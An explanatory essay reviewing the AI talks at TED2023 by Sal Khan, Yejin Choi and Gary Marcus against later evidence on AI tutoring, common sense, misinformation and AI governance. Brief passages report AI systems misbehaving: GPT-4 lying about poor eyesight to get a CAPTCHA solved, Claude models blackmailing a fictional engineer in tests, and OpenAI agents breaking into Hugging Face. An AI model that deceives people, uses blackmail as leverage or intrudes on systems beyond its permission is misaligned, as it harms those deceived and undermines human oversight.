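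Later research has found much smaller effects. In 2020 the economists Andre Nickow, Philip Oreopoulos and Vincent Quan combined 96 randomised trials of tutoring and found an average gain of 0.37 standard deviations. In the example above, that is a gain of about four points instead of 20, enough to move the average student to the 64th percentile. This is still a large gain for an educational programme, but Khan gave his audience only Bloom's figure.

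Some of the benefit may also come from the human tutor. Matthew Kraft, an economist at Brown University, told Education Week (2026) that a lasting relationship with a tutor can motivate students and help the tutor adapt to them. Chris Agnew, who studies AI in education at Stanford, said in the same article that "access to a tool is not enough".

### What Khanmigo did on stage

Khan showed an algebra exercise with Khanmigo beside it. When the student asked for the answer, Khanmigo replied that it was a tutor and asked what the next step should be. When the student made a mistake, it asked for their reasoning and guessed that they had not multiplied both terms in a bracket by negative two. In a programming exercise, it explained why only one of two clouds was moving. It could also debate with students, take turns with them in writing a story, and play characters from books. A student in India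 had asked its Jay Gatsby why he kept staring at the green light, and apologised at the end for taking up his time. Teachers could switch off the tutoring mode so that Khanmigo would explain answers and draft lesson plans.

Khan said the model had improved at mathematics when the developers let it write private notes before it replied. In one note, the model wrote that its answer differed from the student's and that it should ask for an explanation without pointing out a mistake.

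Khan responded to fears of cheating by saying that Khanmigo does not give students answers, that teachers can read every conversation, and that a second AI monitors the conversations. Khan Academy's *Sal Khan’s 2023 TED Talk* also mentions a daily limit on use and automatic emails to an adult about inappropriate conversations. But these safeguards apply only inside Khanmigo, so a student who wants the answer can use another chatbot.

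At the end of his talk, Khan argued that if people stopped AI work out of fear, those who follow rules would slow down while criminals and totalitarian governments would speed up and end up with the best AI. He asked for "reasonable regulations" when problems appear, and for people to "fight like hell for the positive use cases" rather than simply hope for the best. The second request does not conflict with the pause that some of his fellow speakers wanted, because the pause letter did not cover existing products, and a school could have used Khanmigo throughout a pause.

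### What happened in classrooms

Khanmigo had a few thousand users at the time of the talk. As more people tried it, its mathematics proved less reliable than the demonstration suggested. In February 2024, The Wall Street Journal reported that it made basic errors, such as when subtracting 17 from 343. Khan says the models are now far better at mathematics.

A bigger difficulty was getting students to use the tutor. In 2026 Khan said that the first version of Khanmigo had not changed learning as much as many had hoped. Some people concluded that AI tutoring had failed, but Khan disagreed in *Khanmigo’s First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI*, writing that Khanmigo behaved like a human tutor for the students who engaged with it. However, it was placed beside the exercises and did not start conversations, so students had to notice that they needed help and know how to ask for it. The struggling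 students whom Bloom's result suggested tutoring could lift are probably the least likely to do either. The new version starts the conversation by asking students to explain how they reached an answer, though they can still ignore it.

To show that the approach works, Khan cites gains on state mathematics tests among students in Newark, New Jersey, who used Khan Academy. He does not separate the effect of Khanmigo from that of the lessons and exercises the site offered long before it, so the gains are weak evidence about AI tutoring. His essay also ends by inviting school districts to request a demonstration.

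### What the trials show

The most careful survey of the evidence is the November 2026 edition of *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, a Stanford review. Walker, Fesler and colleagues had 1,686 papers to draw on, but only 52 met their standard for evidence of cause and effect. Most of the new trials involved university students, and only five tested tools for students in American schools. Schwartz (2026) reported on the review for Education Week in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?*, noting that some uses looked more promising than others but almost all came with caveats.

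Results depend heavily on what students use AI for. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students either an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, a version that gave hints designed by teachers, or no AI. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, but when the researchers took it away, those students did 17% worse than classmates who had never had it. The version with hints raised practice scores by 127% and largely avoided the later harm, which supports Khan's decision to withhold answers. But students who used that version did no better on the final test than those without AI, so the trial does not support his larger promise.

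A smaller trial in 2025 was more encouraging. Google and the education company Eedi tested an AI tutor with 165 students in five British secondary schools, with a human tutor checking each message before the student saw it. After AI tutoring, students solved 66.2% of new problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7% after help from a human tutor alone. The sample was small for measuring a difference of that size, and having a human check every message removes much of the saving that makes AI tutoring attractive.

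Newer trials have had mixed results, according to Walker and colleagues. In one, American high-school students who used an interactive AI tool did better than those who used a digital textbook, both immediately and several days later. Another trial in American schools found no clear overall improvement on a delayed test, and several more found that AI tutors or hints added nothing to ordinary materials. No trial has yet shown gains that last beyond the short term. Students often enjoy working with AI even when they learn no more from it, so the student enthusiasm Khan quoted on stage is a poor guide to how much they learn.

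The review also supports the worry about other chatbots. After ChatGPT appeared, students on one mathematics platform spent less time on problems they could easily paste into it than on problems with graphs. They then did relatively worse on the easily pasted kind in supervised tests.

Some meta-analyses, which combine the results of earlier studies, are more favourable, but *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) reports that an audit of such studies found serious flaws that peer review had missed. All 39 had reached positive conclusions. In *Research on AI Tutoring*, the National Student Support Accelerator advises schools to prefer AI that helps human tutors, because there is not yet enough evidence for tutoring by AI alone.

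Khan's second promise, an assistant for every teacher, has somewhat better support. In the March edition of the Stanford review, Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026) found that teachers who used AI spent less time planning lessons without lowering the quality of the lessons. AI drafts also helped teachers give more and better feedback. But Meltzer (2026) reports in *AI-generated lesson plans save teachers time. Just don’t let the kids know* that students can lose motivation when they know their teacher used AI. Walker and colleagues describe a trial in which a general AI assistant for teachers lowered achievement among the students of weaker teachers, possibly because those teachers were less able to judge and adapt its suggestions.

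## What did Yejin Choi and Gary Marcus warn about, and what came of it?

Choi and Marcus spoke straight after Brockman. Both thought the technology he had just demonstrated was unreliable and that larger versions alone would not fix it. They wanted a different kind of research, and Marcus also wanted a global body to govern the systems companies were already selling.

### Three questions that GPT-4 got wrong

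Choi, in *Why AI Is Incredibly Smart and Shockingly Stupid*, granted that AI had beaten a champion at the board game Go and passed the bar exam for lawyers. She then described three everyday questions that GPT-4 had failed:

1. Five pieces of clothing take five hours to dry in the sun. How long do 30 take? GPT-4 answered 30 hours. Clothes dry side by side, so the answer is still five hours if there is room to hang them all. The model had scaled up the time where nothing needed scaling.
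2. How can someone measure six litres with a 12-litre jug and a six-litre jug? They can simply fill the small one. GPT-4 gave four steps of filling and pouring, and ended by finding the six litres in the jug it had just emptied. Many well-known jug puzzles do need several pours, so the model may have imitated those.
3. Would cycling over a bridge that hangs above nails, screws and broken glass cause a flat tyre? GPT-4 thought it highly likely. Choi presumed it had not worked out that the road surface never touches the sharp objects.

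Choi used these failures to show that a high exam score does not guarantee common sense, the unspoken knowledge of how the physical and social world works. Developers could add similar puzzles to the training data, but she thought that would miss the point, because people solve such puzzles without practising them and children acquire basic common sense without reading a trillion words.

Choi picked her three questions because GPT-4 failed them, so they can't show how often it failed. It did well on standard tests. OpenAI reported that it scored 95.3% on HellaSwag, about the same as people. Choi had helped create that test, which involves choosing the sensible continuation of an everyday scene, in 2019. Her questions probably exposed a narrower weakness, with problems that only look like a familiar type.

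The original three are no longer a useful test, because the talk has been online since April 2023 and newer models have probably been trained on the answers. SimpleBench, a set of over 200 mostly unpublished trick questions from the maker of the YouTube channel AI Explained, is a better test. In autumn 2024 the best model scored about 42%, while a small group of people scored about 84%. By November 2025 Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached about 76%. The leading models of December 2026 are more than a year newer, so the remaining gap has probably shrunk or closed.

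Choi had called such mistakes an "unavoidable side effect" of brute-force scale, but they turned out to be largely avoidable in large language models. Scale was part of the remedy, but since late 2024 companies have also trained models to reason at length before they answer. This fits her suspicion that progress would need new methods as well as more computing power.

### Dark matter and paperclips

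Choi compared common sense to dark matter. Only 5% of the universe is ordinary matter that people can see, and astronomers infer dark matter from its effect on visible things, such as the path of light. In her analogy, written text is the visible part of language, and the invisible part is the unspoken rules about how objects and people behave, which shape what people write and how they understand it.

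The comparison also suggests a reply to Choi, that a model could infer some unspoken rules from their effects on a trillion words of text, as astronomers infer dark matter from its effects. She accepted that models were learning more and more common sense this way, but did not think the result was robust.

Choi connected common sense to safety through a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which someone asks an AI to make as many paperclips as possible and it kills people to use them as raw material. She said the AI does this because it lacks a basic understanding of human values. Adding the rule "do not kill humans" would not help, because the AI might then kill all the trees. Nobody could list everything else it should avoid, such as stealing, lying or spreading fake news.

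Her point about rules is sound, but Bostrom's example is more about an AI's goals than its understanding. His AI could understand human values perfectly and still care only about paperclips. The Claude models that blackmailed a fictional engineer in Anthropic's tests could surely have explained why blackmail is wrong. Better common sense would prevent accidents caused by misunderstood instructions, but would do little about Yudkowsky's worry that training gives an AI the wrong goals.

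### Smaller models and open data

Choi's other objection was that AI concentrated power in a few companies. Only they could afford to train the largest models, which outside researchers could not properly inspect. She also mentioned the carbon emissions from training.

Choi distinguished the raw web text that models learn from, which contains racism, sexism and misinformation, from the examples that workers write for training and their judgements of a model's answers. She compared the examples to textbooks and the judgements to a private tutor. Companies kept both secret. Choi wanted them open so that people could check whose norms an AI was learning. Her teams at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had published their own collections of common-sense facts and moral judgements for anyone to correct.

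Her team was also working on symbolic knowledge distillation. In this method, researchers have a very large language model write short statements of everyday knowledge, for example that someone who receives a gift will probably feel grateful. People can inspect and correct these statements, and researchers can use them to train a much smaller, cheaper model. But the method still requires a large model, so it can spread the benefits of scale more widely without removing the need for it.

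Anderson asked what a child has besides more input and some human feedback. Choi answered that children form hypotheses and test them by experimenting on the world. AI agents now do something similar in software. For example, they have devised and tested repairs for misbehaving models, although they have much less contact with the physical world. The psychologist Alison Gopnik was still contrasting AI with children in *What Children Can Do and AI Can't* (2026).

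Anderson then challenged Choi's line that nobody reaches the moon by making the world's tallest building "one inch taller at a time". He said that to most users, language models seemed to be improving at a breathtaking and accelerating pace. Choi agreed that scaling produced real learning and improved performance across the board, but she thought a certain quality of learning was still missing, and nobody yet knew whether scale alone could supply it. She also asked whether, even if it could, people wanted enormous models that only a few could create and own. She expected the best results from combining new ideas with models of some middle size, rather than the largest or smallest possible.

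This reply was more cautious than the talk, and its last part, which Choi has emphasised since, does not depend on how clever the models become. In her September 2025 speech to the UN Security Council, *A Call for Expanding the AI Frontier for All*, Choi (2025) praised AI's contribution to science and did not mention silly mistakes. She still argued that children learn common sense by observing the world, and called for systems that learn from far less data and recognise what they do not know. She added that leading models did worse in many languages other than English. Choi also asked governments to fund risky research, build public datasets and computing resources, and train researchers in countries that lack them. UN News (2025) presented her speech as a call to broaden access.

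In November 2026 Choi and her Stanford colleague Carlos Guestrin launched a company, Noeri, with $110 million from Menlo Ventures, Nvidia and others (Dina, 2026, *Noeri raises $110m from Menlo and Nvidia for self-improving AI*). Noeri helps businesses build specialised AIs from their own data. *The plural of intelligence*, on the company's website, contrasts this with a single superintelligence "owned by a few". Choi now has a commercial interest in her old argument. The product also leaves out part of her 2023 remedy, because she wanted training data that anybody could inspect and each customer's AI stays private.

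### Marcus on false stories

Marcus, a critic of AI from within the field, had programmed since he was eight and had sold an AI company to Uber. He mainly feared that language models would make it easy to flood the world with convincing lies. He told the audience that a friend had needed only ten minutes to make one write a story in which TED conspired with space aliens.

Models also produced falsehoods nobody had asked for. ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment scandal about a real professor and cited a Washington Post article that did not exist. Another system claimed that Elon Musk had died in a car crash in March 2018. It had combined pieces of true reports that someone had died in a Tesla that month and that Musk runs Tesla. In the GZERO World interview *Getting to know generative AI with Gary Marcus*, Marcus called language models "the least reliable AI technique that's ever gone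 mainstream".

His example of bias came from Allie Miller, who had given ChatGPT a list of interests and asked for job ideas. It suggested fashion when she added that she was a woman, but replaced fashion with engineering when she changed this to a man. One comparison is weak evidence, because a chatbot can give different answers to the same question, and OpenAI was constantly adjusting the model. A researcher would need to repeat the comparison many times to measure a bias.

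Marcus also described how a model deceived a person in a safety test before GPT-4's release. The model needed someone to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the person asked whether it was a robot, it claimed to have poor eyesight, and the person solved the puzzle. Marcus worried that programs such as AutoGPT, which let one AI system direct another, could soon help scammers deceive millions of people at once. In 2023 such programs were clumsy. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 used the same idea and were far more capable, though no scammer was directing them.

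### Joining two kinds of AI

Marcus blamed the false stories on how language models store knowledge. These models are neural networks, which learn patterns from examples, and he argued that they record statistics about words instead of facts about people and things. Symbolic AI, the older rival approach, works with explicit facts and logical rules. GPS route planning and most ordinary software are symbolic. Symbolic systems are good at facts and reasoning, but people have to build much of each one by hand, while a neural network can learn many tasks with little custom work.

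Marcus wanted to combine the two, and compared the result to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's account of human thought, in which fast intuition works alongside slow, deliberate reasoning. He admitted that he didn't know how to build such a hybrid, but cited the human brain as evidence that it was possible.

Anderson suggested that human feedback might already give models some of the wisdom Marcus found in the symbolic tradition. Marcus replied that the resulting guardrails were unreliable because they were triggered by particular words. When someone asked GPT what the religion of the first Jewish president would be, it gave a long, evasive answer, although the question states the religion. When asked about a seven-foot-tall president, it answered that people of all heights had been president.

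The leading systems of 2026 combine neural networks with symbolic software, though mostly in a looser way than Marcus had in mind. A language model selects the steps, then uses a search engine, a calculator or a program it has just written for those that must be exact. Brockman had shown an early version about an hour before Marcus's talk, when ChatGPT wrote and ran code to draw its graphs. Marcus was right that pattern learning would benefit from exact reasoning, but companies could get much of that benefit without redesigning the neural network.

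Marcus's forecasts about scaling have done worse. In 2012 he called deep learning a better ladder that would not necessarily reach the moon, a line he repeated in his slides for the International Monetary Fund, *AI isn't over yet nor yet in the right place*. In October 2025 he still thought that the promise of scaling was petering out and that human-level AI was many years away, according to Zuckerman's notes in *Govern or Be Governed*. Within a year AI agents were beating experienced human researchers at repairing faults in AI models. Those agents still run on large language models, so the approach had much more room to improve than he expected.

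### An international agency for AI

Marcus did not trust companies to make AI truthful on their own, because their incentives might not match the public's, so he proposed a global body, the International Agency for AI. On the day of the session, The Economist published a fuller version of the proposal, *The world needs an international agency for artificial intelligence*, by Marcus and Anka Reuel, then a doctoral student in computer science at Stanford.

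The agency would have two roles, governance and research. For governance, Marcus wanted developers to release a powerful model in phases, as drug companies test a medicine on small groups first, and to make a documented case that it was safe before giving it to 100 million people. The agency would also advise on unplanned uses, such as an employer pasting a candidate's whole file into ChatGPT and asking it to assess the candidate. For research, it would build tools that companies had little commercial reason to develop, such as ones for measuring misinformation. Nobody could say how much misinformation existed, how fast it was growing or how much of it came from AI.

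Marcus and Reuel offered two models for their agency. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has inspection rights, whereas the International Civil Aviation Organization mainly advises countries that make their own laws. They did not choose between them, which left open whether their agency would have the power to stop anyone. Yudkowsky's proposal, by contrast, relied on force. Marcus and Reuel also cited a poll of 13,000 people in 11 countries, in which 91% agreed that AI needs careful management. Almost anyone can agree with that, so the poll is weak evidence of support for a new agency.

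The libertarian Reason Foundation's *An international AI regulatory agency would threaten free speech, politicize AI* warned that governments could use such an agency to monitor people and punish unapproved uses. The risk is most serious when the agency considers how to penalise misinformation, because somebody would have to decide what counts as false. It is much less serious for safety tests and measurement, which the agency could do without policing speech.

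When Anderson asked whether the UN could set up the agency or it would need philanthropists, Marcus was open to both. He thought it would take many conversations, and noted that even Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had just endorsed global governance on television.

### From TED to the Senate

About two weeks after his talk, Marcus wrote in *Scientists, Governments, and Corporations Urgently Need to Work Together* that he had spent all his time since TED gathering collaborators, and he appealed to philanthropists for money. On 16 May 2023, he testified at a US Senate hearing alongside Sam Altman and IBM's Christina Montgomery, according to Aventine's *The Race to Control AI*.

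Before the Senate hearing, Altman told Marcus that he supported an international agency. Marcus replied that he should tell the Senate, and Altman did, saying that he "wanted to echo support for what Mr. Marcus said". Marcus (2023), in *Controlling AI*, thought Altman was at least partly sincere but did not think his sincerity mattered much. He was more afraid of regulatory capture, in which the largest companies shape the rules to protect themselves. He wanted governments to approve any AI before large-scale release and independent outsiders to audit it afterwards.

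In July 2023, at a UN summit in Geneva, Marcus announced the Center for the Advancement of Trustworthy AI, which he was founding with Reuel and Karen Bakker. *Jumpstarting AI Governance* described the organisation and named the Omidyar Network as its first philanthropic partner. It would offer "governance-in-a-box", a cheap package of tools, training and advice for countries without the expertise to regulate AI. The organisation was much smaller than the agency and had no power over developers.

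### What international bodies have built

No agency of the kind Marcus described exists as of December 2026, but the UN has built parts of one. Klare (2025) reported in *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* that the UN held high-level meetings on the risks and benefits of AI in September 2025. An International Scientific Panel on AI was due to present its preliminary report in July 2026, at the first session of a Global Dialogue in which every country has a seat. A separate network of national AI institutes is developing shared ways to test models.

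These bodies cover much of the research role, but the governance role is still mostly unfilled. In *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, Chesterman and Hall (2026) called for an international AI agency that would go further. It would set common standards for testing and incident reports but would not license every model. They suggested that a coalition of willing countries start it without waiting for the United States and China. They also criticised Altman's proposal that month for a US-led forum because it left out the UN.

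On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. His request is closer to the institution Marcus wanted, but neither it nor the Paris Call has created one.

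Marcus can clearly take credit for Altman's endorsement in the Senate and for his own centre. His link to the UN's work is much weaker. Legal scholars had proposed an AI agency modelled on the IAEA by 2021, and Chesterman and Hall, both involved in the UN's advisory body on AI, make their case without mentioning him. In June 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, called for something like an IAEA for AI and for a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory. Marcus had proposed a CERN for AI in 2017, but he said only that Sunak's call was in line with what he "and others" had hoped for. The European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, later used the phrase too. The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* links her version to Europe's need to catch up in technology, whereas Marcus, in *A CERN for AI and the Global Governance*, wants one for safety.

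### Marcus grades the session

When TED2024 opened in April 2024, Marcus reviewed how the previous year's talks had held up, though he did not grade Wang. He divided the speakers into optimists, a pessimist (Yudkowsky) and two realists, Choi and himself, and concluded that the realists had been the best calibrated.

His verdict that Choi was right about unreliable models was fair at the time, but it covered only half of her talk. She had also doubted that scaling could solve the problem, and a year was too short to test that. Models have improved rapidly since then, so his verdict now seems weaker.

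Marcus criticized Brockman's image generation for getting letters wrong, a problem newer image generators have largely fixed. His criticism of the Humane AI pin has held up better, since Humane withdrew the device in February 2025. He was also right that Khan's revolution in education would be harder than it looked, but he attributed the difficulty to math errors. Khan says these are now much rarer, and the more lasting difficulty has been getting students to use the tutor.

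Marcus joked about Yudkowsky's forecast, saying that AI had not killed everyone so far. This is a poor test, because Yudkowsky gave no date and was describing a machine nobody had yet built. Marcus also saw no progress in a year toward a machine with the means or the motive to destroy humanity, which was a defensible view in 2024. Since then, models have blackmailed people in fictional tests, and agents have broken into another company's computers. These incidents are still far from extinction, but they are movement in the direction Yudkowsky feared.

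Marcus gave himself credit for correctly warning that criminals and propagandists would use language models, though many people expected some misuse. His bolder claim was that a flood of misinformation would threaten democracy, but he had told the TED audience that nobody had the tools to measure it.
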